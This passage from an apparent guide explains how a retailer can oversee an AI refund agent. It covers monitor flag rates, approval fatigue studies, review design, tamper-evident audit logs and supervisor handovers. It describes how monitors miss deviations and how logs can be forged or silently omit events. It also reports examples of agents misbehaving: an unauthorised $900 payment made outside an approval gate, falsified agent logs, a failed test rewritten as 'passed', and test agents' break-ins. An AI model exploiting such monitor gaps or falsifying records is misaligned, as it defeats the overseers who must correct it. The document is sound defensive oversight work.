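An escalation path works only if the people on it read the cases sent to them. Helen Brandt can't read them all if the monitor sends more than she has time for, and she may stop looking closely if nearly every case she opens is harmless.

### A day's flags

Suppose the retailer's monitor catches 90% of deviations and wrongly flags 1% of the decisions that follow the policy. An average day has 105 deviations and 9,895 clean decisions, so the monitor produces:

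flags = 0.90 × 105 + 0.01 × 9,895 ≈ 193

Reviewing a day's flags at four minutes each takes about 13 hours. That adds up to 90 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs. Fewer than 3% of the flags concern major deviations, and about half are false alarms. The monitor wrongly flags only about 1% of clean decisions, but there are so many clean decisions that these false alarms roughly equal the deviations it catches.

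| | False alarms on 1% of clean cases | False alarms on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Minor deviations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Major deviations flagged | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 99 | 20 |
| Total flags a day | 193 | 114 |
| Review time at four minutes each | 12.9 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Share of flags that are major | 2.3% | 3.9% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% saves more than five hours a day but still leaves a full day's work. Even a perfect monitor would leave seven hours of review, because there are 105 real deviations. The retailer therefore also has to make the agent deviate less. If correcting the agent's date rule halved the minor deviations, the monitor with the lower false-alarm rate would send about 69 flags, which would take 4.6 hours to review.

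A monitor with fewer false alarms may also miss more, as happened with Claude Code's two-stage classifier. If the change lowered the retailer's catch rate from 90% to 80%, the monitor would miss about seven major deviations a week instead of three or four.

False alarms do more damage when the monitor labels them as major, because the software then pauses the agent. If the monitor labeled one in ten of its 99 daily false alarms as major, the software would pause the agent unnecessarily about ten times a day, roughly twice as often as it would for real major deviations.

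Jarmak recommends treating the time available for review as part of the monitor's settings. She cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which escalating selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving covertly in a test, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same gain.

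### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving because they keep clicking "approve". It differs from automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output. A reviewer who distrusts the agent can still suffer from approval fatigue if, after 50 harmless requests, she expects the next one to be harmless too.

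According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

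Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people and don't show how any one person's attention changed over time.

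The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it had replaced manual approval as the default for many Claude Code users, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

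People can also overrule a machine for bad reasons. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

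Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The discriminatory AI made them less likely to choose women and Italians, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. But they didn't follow the advice blindly. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, and found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

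Counting how many known deviations Brandt catches when someone plants them in her queue is a better measure of her attention than how often she overrules the monitor or how busy she looks. Neither of those proves that she is judging the monitor's flags well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but missed hidden defects because they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially.

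### The Alibaba field experiment

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks or are largely conceptual. An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba is unusually useful because the workers supervised an agent while serving real customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats from August 2024 involving 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace.

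For the first 14 days, people handled every chat. For the next 17, Alibaba gave the agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, while the other 345 continued without it. The agent took only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats in the study. A designated worker could watch each of the agent's chats and take over at any time, and remained responsible for finishing it. The same workers handled their other chats themselves and typically had about three chats open at once.

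Two monitors could also transfer a chat to the worker. One looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other for requests that had moved beyond the agent's abilities.

Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, the following differences between the two groups are good evidence of what the agent caused.

| Chats | Duration | Customer returns within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
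|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |
| Suitable for the agent | 15% shorter | No clear change | 0.41 lower |
| Other chats | 2% shorter | No clear change | 0.09 higher |

Customers rated only 17% of chats, but the share was similar in both groups. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, returning customers became 2.5 percentage points more common among chats suitable for the agent. The agent may therefore have left a few more problems unsolved than the main result suggests.

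To find out when human intervention helped, the researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled alone. They matched the chats on features such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance, but did not randomise the comparisons.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Customer returns | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
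| Technical escalation: the monitor found the request too hard for the agent | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the monitor detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points more often | 0.93 lower |
| Human-initiated: the worker took over before an alert | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points less often, on weak evidence | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation: the agent finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

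The durations in both tables are converted from the study's logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read the logarithms directly as percentages, which makes the agent's unescalated chats appear 64.6% shorter rather than 48% shorter.

People rescued chats that were too hard for the agent, though these chats lasted longer, including the agent's part, than similar ones that people had handled alone. People did much worse once the monitor had detected frustration, but the matching probably exaggerates that difference. The researchers sorted the agent's chats by what happened later but could match them only on how they began. Customers who became angry with the agent may have been harder to please from the start, and a person might have angered some of them too.

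The chats that nobody took over are the most worrying for a supervisor. Weighted by the number of chats, the four rating changes average a drop of 0.45, close to the randomised result of 0.41. About two-thirds of that drop comes from chats with no escalation. Wang and colleagues suspect the agent's communication style is the cause in these chats, because the customers didn't return more often. A supervisor who reads only escalated cases would miss most of the dissatisfaction, so Brandt should also read a small random sample of the refund agent's unflagged conversations.

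### Less effort after a late takeover

Workers put less effort into emotional escalations after taking them over. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations and 9.9 when they stepped in themselves. A language model that graded the conversations rated 44% of these workers as proactive, against about 57% in the other two groups. Empathy scores were similar across all three groups.

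Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they couldn't save. They also found that emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, while workers who stepped in on their own usually did so much earlier. This suggests the monitor should alert workers sooner, but the study doesn't prove it, because workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked the easier ones. The drop in effort is also modest, about one message in ten. The retailer could test the idea by lowering the monitor's frustration threshold for a random half of its conversations.

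Pay may have affected which chats workers focused on. Their pay for chats suitable for the agent depended on volume, while their pay for other chats included a quality bonus. This could help explain why the other chats improved, but not why effort fell after emotional escalations in particular, because the volume-based pay applied to every chat the agent started.

The agent was a 2024 system, and Alibaba gave it only a small share of requests. A current agent would probably need a human to take over less often and might communicate better, so the ratings in particular may be out of date. The workers' lower effort after late takeovers depends less on the model, but nobody has shown that it would be the same with a better model.

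### Full-time supervisors or people who also do the work

A company can employ people who only supervise agents, or add supervision to the jobs of people who still handle cases. Every supervisor in the Alibaba experiment also handled cases, so the experiment doesn't show which arrangement is better.

Wang and colleagues expect full-time supervisors to notice trouble earlier and step in more willingly, because they have no customers of their own to attend to. But supervisors who no longer handle ordinary cases may gradually forget how, and spending their days with customers the agent has already frustrated could exhaust them.

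Supervisors who also do the work keep their skills and know what a normal case looks like. The experiment also found that when the agent took some of their chats, workers left their remaining chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each. Those chats were slightly faster and got better ratings. But a worker busy with her own customer may not notice that the agent's customer is getting angry.

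The better choice depends partly on how much of the work the agent does. At Alibaba, a small gain on 94% of chats outweighed a larger loss on the other 6%. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the agent's share of chats passed about 18%. The refund agent decides 10,000 requests a day and the staff handle far fewer, so the retailer can't count on gains elsewhere to make up for poor supervision.

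A reasonable compromise is for experienced refunds staff to take turns, each spending part of the week only on the agent's queue and the rest on ordinary cases. The queue would have someone's full attention, and staff would keep their skills current. Brandt would remain the named supervisor and answer for the arrangement. No study discussed here has tested such a rota, so the retailer should compare it with current practice.

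### Fewer approvals

Supervisors have to review requests that stop at the approval gate as well as the monitor's flags. If 100 refunds a day needed approval, at four minutes each, they would add 6.7 hours of work. The simplest way to keep supervisors attentive is to ask them less often, about things that matter more. Claude Code users approve nearly all individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people evidently read them.

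Brandt could similarly make one decision about a group of cases. If a delivery company's strike makes 40 customers late with their returns, she could approve a temporary rule for those orders instead of 40 separate refunds.

The retailer could also remove the gate for a type of refund that managers almost always approve, such as refunds of $200 to $250 for unopened goods that the warehouse has already received. But first it has to find out whether managers approve these refunds because they are valid or approve them without reading the requests. Someone could carefully recheck 300 past approvals. If none was wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which at $250 each means an expected loss of less than $2.50 per refund. The retailer can compare that with the cost of four minutes of a manager's time.

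Some actions should still require human approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier check all of his own coding work but returns to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams. The retailer has the same reason to keep requiring a person's approval for large payments to customers.

### Evidence that is quick to check

Longer explanations don't necessarily make people more careful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Jarmak's test for an explanation is whether it lets the reviewer check something that was previously impossible or impractical to check.

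For the $45 kettle refund, a paragraph of the agent's reasoning would fail that test, but the line "Bought 3 May, refunded 8 June: 36 days, limit 30" would pass because Brandt can check it in seconds against the order record beside it. If better evidence cut the average review from four minutes to 90 seconds, 114 flags would take 2.9 hours instead of 7.6. The full record should remain one click away in case the summary leaves out something important.

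Some claims can't be checked quickly. If a customer falsely says that a zip is broken, her photo may be too unclear to disprove it, and the retailer may have to wait until the warehouse inspects the item. The software should then mark the claim as unverified for Brandt rather than show her a confidence score, which might encourage her to guess.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Another remedy is to make people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

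In some versions, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of three other versions, one made them choose first and then let them revise their choice, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one made them click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Interrupted versions |
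|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and 48% of the time if they were interrupted. Even when interrupted, they did worse than people with no AI. The three interrupted versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slowing people down in general than for having them judge first. The interruptions did not raise overall accuracy, so they are most useful where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as with a payment that nobody can recover.

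Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose its review screen by staff preference would probably pick a less effective one. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so these versions may not help every reviewer.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

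The retailer should use this method sparingly. Two extra minutes per case would add 6.4 hours a day if applied to all 193 flags, but only 20 minutes if applied to ten unclear or apparently major cases. In those cases, the software would show Brandt the facts, and she would record "minor" or "major" and the criterion she used before seeing the monitor's label. If her label differed from the monitor's, her deputy, Luis Ferreira, would review the case before anyone lowered its severity. The agent would stay paused in the meantime if the monitor had labeled the case major.

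### Protected time

None of these methods works if reviewers have to rush. Jarmak cites a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made pathologists' errors from automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. She warns that adding a reflection step while keeping an impossible deadline may leave less time for the most serious cases.

A reviewer with three uninterrupted hours a day can review 45 flags at four minutes each, so the retailer needs two or three reviewers for 114 flags and more than four for 193. Reviewers shouldn't answer customers during those hours or have a target for the number of flags they close. Anthropic's results also suggest changing reviewers before anyone has read 50 cases in a row, although no study has established that as a limit.

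Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they got no feedback on their decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance. Brandt's team could review cases whose outcome is now known for half an hour a week, such as a zip that the warehouse inspected and found to work.

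On some days there will still be too many flags. Minor cases that nobody has settled by 11 p.m. miss the midnight transfer, so an overloaded team will be tempted to clear them without reading them. The software should alert Paul Danso as soon as the queue exceeds what the people on duty can review in time. He can then bring in more reviewers, give the agent fewer requests, or accept that some customers will wait another day for their money.

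## Keeping an audit trail

Suppose the finance director asks in September why the retailer paid $900 for a damaged sofa in June. Helen Brandt may remember the case, but a duty manager who handled a similar one at 3 a.m. may have left the company. The retailer then has only what its systems recorded. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale (2026) specifies that an audit trail should be chronological and "tamper-evident", which means that people can detect changes to it, although it may still be possible to make them.

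### What the record must answer

After a bad refund, someone should be able to find out from the record:

- what the agent saw
- what it did
- under whose authority it acted
- what the monitor flagged
- who decided what to do about it
- what evidence that person had
- who was in charge at that moment

A long log can still lack the information needed to answer these questions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single field missing from every entry can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the system logs. If the retailer's log had no purchase dates, nobody could tell whether any of the 10,000 daily decisions met the 30-day limit.

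*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight groups of fields for each action. They cover the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The retailer also needs the monitor's flag and the name of the supervisor on duty. Its record of the sofa payment might look like this.

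| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and order | Case 0608-31, order 58213 |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 2.3, using its own account |
| Information used | Customer's message, three photos, order record, refund policy version 3 |
| Proposed action | Goodwill payment of $900 |
| Rule check | None; the approval gate did not cover the goodwill function |
| Human approval | None requested |
| Action and effect | 8 June, 11:41:52 (UTC−4): paid $900, which staff cannot cancel |
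| Flag | 11:41:56: over $200 without approval, major |
| Pause | Ordered 11:41:57, confirmed 11:42:00 |
| In charge | Helen Brandt, supervisor on duty |
| Evidence shown | Payment record, customer's message and photos, agent's last 20 actions, agent's explanation |
| First decision | Brandt, 11:46: nobody authorised the payment; passed to Paul Danso |
| Second decision | Danso, 11:55: removed the goodwill function and ordered a search for earlier payments |
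| Restart | Danso, 12:40 |

The software records these details in separate entries as each event happens, and the case number links them. It should copy Brandt's name into the record at the time, because the register may list someone else by September. It should also keep the evidence as she saw it, since staff may later change the order. The record gives two times for the pause because Tallam recommends recording both what each control was instructed to do and whether it did it.

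### Refusals, timeouts and overrides

A log of only completed payments would make some serious deviations look normal. For example, without an entry for the blocked $350 refund described earlier, the log would show only two $175 payments, both under the $200 limit.

The log should also record timeouts. If a $900 request waits all night because the duty manager doesn't answer, the log should show the request, each attempt to reach someone and the expired deadline. Otherwise the agent would appear to have delayed the customer for no reason, and Danso might not notice that the night rota was failing. When Brandt lowers a case from major to minor, the log should show both labels, her name and her reason. It should also include rejected requests, because the retailer can't work out how often reviewers reject requests from the approvals alone.

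Nian and colleagues point out that when a step is missing from the audit trail, a reader can't tell whether it didn't happen or the software failed to record it. The approval field should therefore never be blank. It can read "not required", "none requested", "waiting", "approved", "refused" or "expired".

The system that enforces an approval should also record it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user clicks "confirm" in an agent's chat window and the agent emails a document to a journalist. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue an approval that names the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such approval, so the email breaks the policy even though the agent's log contains a confirmation. The retailer's approval gate should record the amount, customer and payment function that a manager approved.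 Neither the agent's log nor the gate's record can show whether the manager understood the request.

### An identity for the agent

If the refund agent signed in with Brandt's account, the log would show that Brandt had paid $900 for the sofa. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that many systems log an agent's actions exactly as they log the user's. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. A person may also have used the account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

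The refund agent therefore needs an account that no person uses. When an agent acts for an employee, such as a call-centre worker who asks it to process a return, the log should name both. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a method in which the agent exchanges the employee's digital permit for a new signed one that identifies them both. Each further agent in the chain adds its own name. If the retailer divided the refund agent's work among three agents, investigators could see which one misread the claim. *SARC* (2026) warns that summarising such a chain as "the agent decided" loses that information.

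*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), would require logs to include at least seven fields: the agent, any user or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision, a timestamp with a linking identifier, the risk state that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. A working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, has since adopted the draft, but it remains unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that the minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. Similarly, an entry that records the action and decision as "refund, allowed" might satisfy the draft without stating the amount.

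International and European standards for AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026. The retailer can't wait for them, but it should use ordinary field names and formats so that it can convert its records later.

### How a hash chain works

An administrator of an ordinary database can change $900 to $90 without leaving a trace. Append-only storage reduces this risk by allowing new entries but blocking changes and deletions. Staff correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the old one. Whoever controls the storage settings may still be able to turn the restriction off.

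A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function converts text of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same text always produces the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so the entries form a chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping digital documents.

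In a toy version, each entry's fingerprint is the remainder when 10 times the previous fingerprint, plus the amount in the entry, is divided by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | If someone changes $900 to $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary refund | $60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2. Goodwill payment | $900 | 45 | 11 |
| 3. Agent paused | $0 | 62 | 13 |

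If a forger changes only the amount in the second entry, a checker calculates a fingerprint of 11 for that entry, but the log has 45. If the forger replaces 45 with 11, the third entry no longer matches, because its fingerprint is now calculated as 13 and the log has 62. The forger has to replace every fingerprint from the edited entry onwards.

The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing $900 to $803 would leave the fingerprint at 45, for example. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies it to each entry *n* like this:

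fingerprint *n* = SHA-256(fingerprint *n* − 1, sequence number *n*, content of entry *n*)

The sequence number helps a checker distinguish a missing entry from an edited one.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints. The forged version above would then have the fingerprints 60, 11 and 13 and would pass every internal check. Only someone who had kept the original final fingerprint, 62, would notice the forgery. A chain can also miss a change to its last entry. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log, the chain alone exposed nine of the changes but not the one to the final entry.

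The remedy, called anchoring, is to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place the retailer's administrators can't alter. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that the interval between anchors determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. With hourly anchoring, someone could remove up to about 417 of the retailer's decisions this way, so the retailer might also anchor after every major deviation.

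Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their logs on a public blockchain. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one, at assumed fees. They think anchoring is worthwhile mainly when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log. The retailer could solve this cheaply by sending the fingerprints to its outside auditor.

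### Comparing two independent records

Even an anchored chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and making Aider write false entries as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

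Logs can also lose events without any sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the logs of SWE-agent, another coding agent, left out some of the actions the model requested. When SWE-agent rejected a reply from the model, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

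Careful reading often fails to reveal that such logs have been altered. Three AI models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but two of them recognised only 49% of the logs that the researchers had altered. The third recognised 85%, but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. Panels of three people recognised 37% of the altered logs.

Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own record, outside the agent's control, of messages to and from the model and of programs that ran. They then looked for events missing from the agent's log and for entries with no matching event. In the test with rules fixed beforehand, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. The retailer can use the same method but shouldn't expect the same rates, because these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

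A company's bank already keeps an independent list of payments, and the company's email system keeps one of messages. Software can compare both lists with the agent's log each night. Any payment that appears only in the bank's list or only in the log needs investigation. The comparison can't reveal that the agent opened a customer's file unless the order system records that separately. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the wider internet, in which the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier.

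Independent records also determine what the retailer can claim. Suppose it tells its auditor that a manager approved every refund above $200 in June. If the approval log is complete, one payment above $200 without a matching approval disproves the claim. To confirm it, someone has to match every payment above $200 on the bank's list with an approval. Zhao adds that some cases can't be decided. If a storage fault destroyed an hour of approvals, the retailer should report the lost log, but it shouldn't conclude that the managers approved nothing during that hour.

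### Summaries and explanations

Danso will usually read a summary, such as "42 late refunds this week", instead of the entries behind it. Jarmak recommends keeping the original record unchanged and building summaries in a separate store, noting where each item came from and which version of the software produced it. If the retailer finds that a report counted the 30 days from delivery instead of purchase, it can rerun the report from the original entries, which it couldn't do if it had overwritten them with the weekly total.

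The original entries are also easier to search when they have separate fields. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, but only one was relevant. A search of the correct field returned only that match. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so real investigations would probably show a smaller difference.

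An agent's stated reasoning needs more caution than its actions, because a model can give a plausible explanation that is wrong. Even a perfect copy of the explanation proves only that the model produced it. In one of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the software changed the result of a failed test to "passed" before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in both the agent's log and the messages to the model. The researchers' separate list of programs that ran included the test's exit code, which showed the failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

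Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may contain private information, and that some providers prohibit logging it. The retailer should still keep the short explanation that Brandt saw in the alert, labelled as the agent's, because it may have influenced her decision.

### How much to log

Log entries are quick to record and take up little space. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, each event took about 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checked each action before it ran. If each of the retailer's decisions produced ten events, a year of entries would take up about 19 gigabytes. One two-megabyte customer photo per request would add 20 gigabytes a day, so the retailer should store each photo once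 and put only its fingerprint in the log.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the log includes. A complete log would contain customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps details of their health, and a thief who copied it would get all of them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends collecting no more than an audit needs and giving each reader a different view. Engineers might see errors and software versions, while a customer would see only the actions that concerned her. The retailer can also record that the agent opened a customer's file without copying the file's contents into the log.

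aiAuthZ can delete personal data even though nobody may change its log. The chain covers a fingerprint of each message, while the message itself is stored separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the software erases the message and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes its checks, and the decision and its outcome remain on record. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether such a method satisfies data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details identify someone.

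The retailer should log all payments, messages, refusals and human decisions. Nobody will read 10,000 decisions a day, so software should compare the log with the bank's and email system's lists, and people should read the cases it flags and a small random sample. A log doesn't prevent harm if it goes unread, and Anthropic had records of its test agents' break-ins for months before a review discovered them.

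### Common faults

A missing name is the fault that most often matters for supervisors. The retailer could not tell from the entry "Approved by customer operations" whether Brandt, Ferreira or a duty manager made the decision. *Troubleshooting* (2026), a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's tools, advises firms that can't show who approved a response to check that their software captures the reviewer's identity. Each approval should also include the agent's identifier, the conversation's identifier and a time zone.

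If two systems' clocks disagree, the log can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the agent pays a refund at 10:04:30 and a manager approves it at 10:05:00. If the payment system's clock is a minute fast, the log will show the payment at 10:05:30, apparently after the approval. The retailer should set all its systems from the same time source. The payment entry should also include the approval's identifier, because a payment made before approval would have none.

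Gaps between systems are harder to close. A program may crash after paying a refund but before saving the result, so it should record the payment it is about to make, then record the outcome. If the outcome is missing, staff should check with the bank before anyone pays again. Gaps between companies can last longer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) observes that Hugging Face could see the attack on its systems but had no standard way to trace it to OpenAI, which held the records linking the agents to its own test. Emails from the refund agent could include a case number for customers to quote when they complain.

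Finally, the agent's account must be able to send entries to a separate logging service but not change or delete them. People whose work might be checked against the log shouldn't be able to alter it either. Joan Whitlock is responsible for the approval gate, so someone else should administer the log, and Brandt shouldn't be able to delete records of her own decisions. If the logging service stops working, the payment system should hold refunds until the service recovers. Before launch, staff should practise reconstructing a refund from the log alone.

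## Changing supervisors without leaving an agent unowned

The refund agent will probably keep running after Helen Brandt stops supervising it. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, it will still make 10,000 decisions the next day. An agent that runs with no active person in charge is called an orphaned agent.

### Events that call for a new supervisor

*Transfer Responsibilities*, a guide from the identity-management software vendor EmpowerID, lists three reasons to transfer someone's responsibilities: leaving the company, changing department and taking extended leave. The retailer should add reorganisation, conflict of interest and overload.

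| Event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Brandt resigns | Appoint a successor before her last day |
| New role | Brandt moves to marketing | Appoint a successor, even though her account stays active |
| Leave | Two weeks' holiday, or six months' parental leave | The deputy covers the holiday; a new supervisor takes over for the six months |
| Reorganisation | Refunds move from customer operations to finance | Find out who now runs the process, and change the next escalation tier too |
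| Conflict of interest | A friend of Brandt's requests a refund, or her bonus comes to depend only on speed | Pass the friend's case to the deputy; correct the bonus or replace her |
| Overload | The queue exceeds the reviewers' time for three weeks running | Add reviewers, or give some of her agents to someone else |

Software that reads staff records can detect a departure and most changes of role. It won't detect a new bonus scheme, or a move of refunds to finance that leaves Brandt's job title the same, so Paul Danso should ask about changes like these at each review of the register entry.

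### The handover in order

A planned handover has five steps:

1. The successor accepts. Luis Ferreira, the deputy, reads the register entry and the past month's major deviations, passes the stop test from his own login, and agrees in writing.
2. The powers move. Ferreira becomes the agent's sponsor, and Brandt loses the power to approve refunds or lower a deviation's severity.
3. Open cases move. Each one goes to Ferreira by name, with Brandt's notes and its original deadline.
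4. Old approvals expire, including any temporary rules that Brandt approved for groups of refunds.
5. The retailer records the change, with the time, the person who authorised it and the cases that moved.

The new supervisor accepts the role before the register is updated, because otherwise the register could list someone who doesn't know they have the job. For a few hours, both the old and new supervisors can have the power to pause the agent, since an unnecessary pause does limited harm. Approval powers should transfer at a single moment so that the two don't give different answers to the same request.

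Danso should choose Brandt's successor, because a sponsor in Microsoft Entra can change an agent's sponsors, and Brandt could otherwise appoint her own replacement without asking anyone. The retailer also has to update the alert messages and phone rota, which still list Brandt. Ferreira's promotion leaves the deputy's job empty, and someone has to fill that too.

If the retailer dismisses a supervisor without notice, it should remove her powers first and have the deputy act in her place until a successor accepts.

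A handover can also break an agent that relies on its supervisor's own accounts. When a customer of Zapier, an automation company, transfers an agent to a colleague, the agent loses the old owner's private app connections but keeps the shared ones. The refund agent has its own account, so it would keep working, but an agent that opened order records through Brandt's login would need a new connection before she left.

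### Numbered periods of authority

The payment system already rejects approvals more than 30 minutes old. But if Brandt approves a refund at 3:40 p.m. and hands over at 4:00, the agent could still use her approval at 4:05.

Jarmak describes a similar problem with coding agents. A coordinating program gives a job to one worker program, stops receiving responses from it and gives the job to another. The first worker was only slow, and it later tries to save its changes without having been notified that the job was reassigned. Jarmak's remedy is an "ownership epoch", a number that rises each time the job changes hands. Each worker attaches the number it received with the job to every change it attempts, and the system being changed rejects any number lower than the current one. She takes the principle from Chubby, a Google locking service that Mike Burrows described in 2006.

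Her subject is software workers, but the retailer could apply the same rule to people. Brandt's time as supervisor would be period 1 and Ferreira's period 2. The payment system would add one condition to its existing checks:

period on the approval = agent's current period

An approval should get its period number when the approver opens the request. If it got the number on reaching the payment system, an approval delayed on Brandt's phone could arrive after the handover and count as period 2. The payment system must check the number when it pays. Jarmak warns that checking only when a job is assigned isn't enough, because the coordinator's information about who is working may be out of date.

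Comparing times instead of numbers would be less reliable, because two systems' clocks may disagree. When a duty manager takes over for the night, the period number stays at 1 because Brandt still answers for the agent. Jarmak similarly keeps the same number when a worker retries a job and raises it only when the job passes to another worker.

An approval with the current number must still pass the payment system's other checks. Refusals and pauses from period 1 should remain in force, since cancelling them could release a payment that someone had stopped. A small operation can store the number in one reliable database. The method doesn't work if nobody records the handover, because Brandt's approvals would still have the current number.

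### A Friday with six approvals pending

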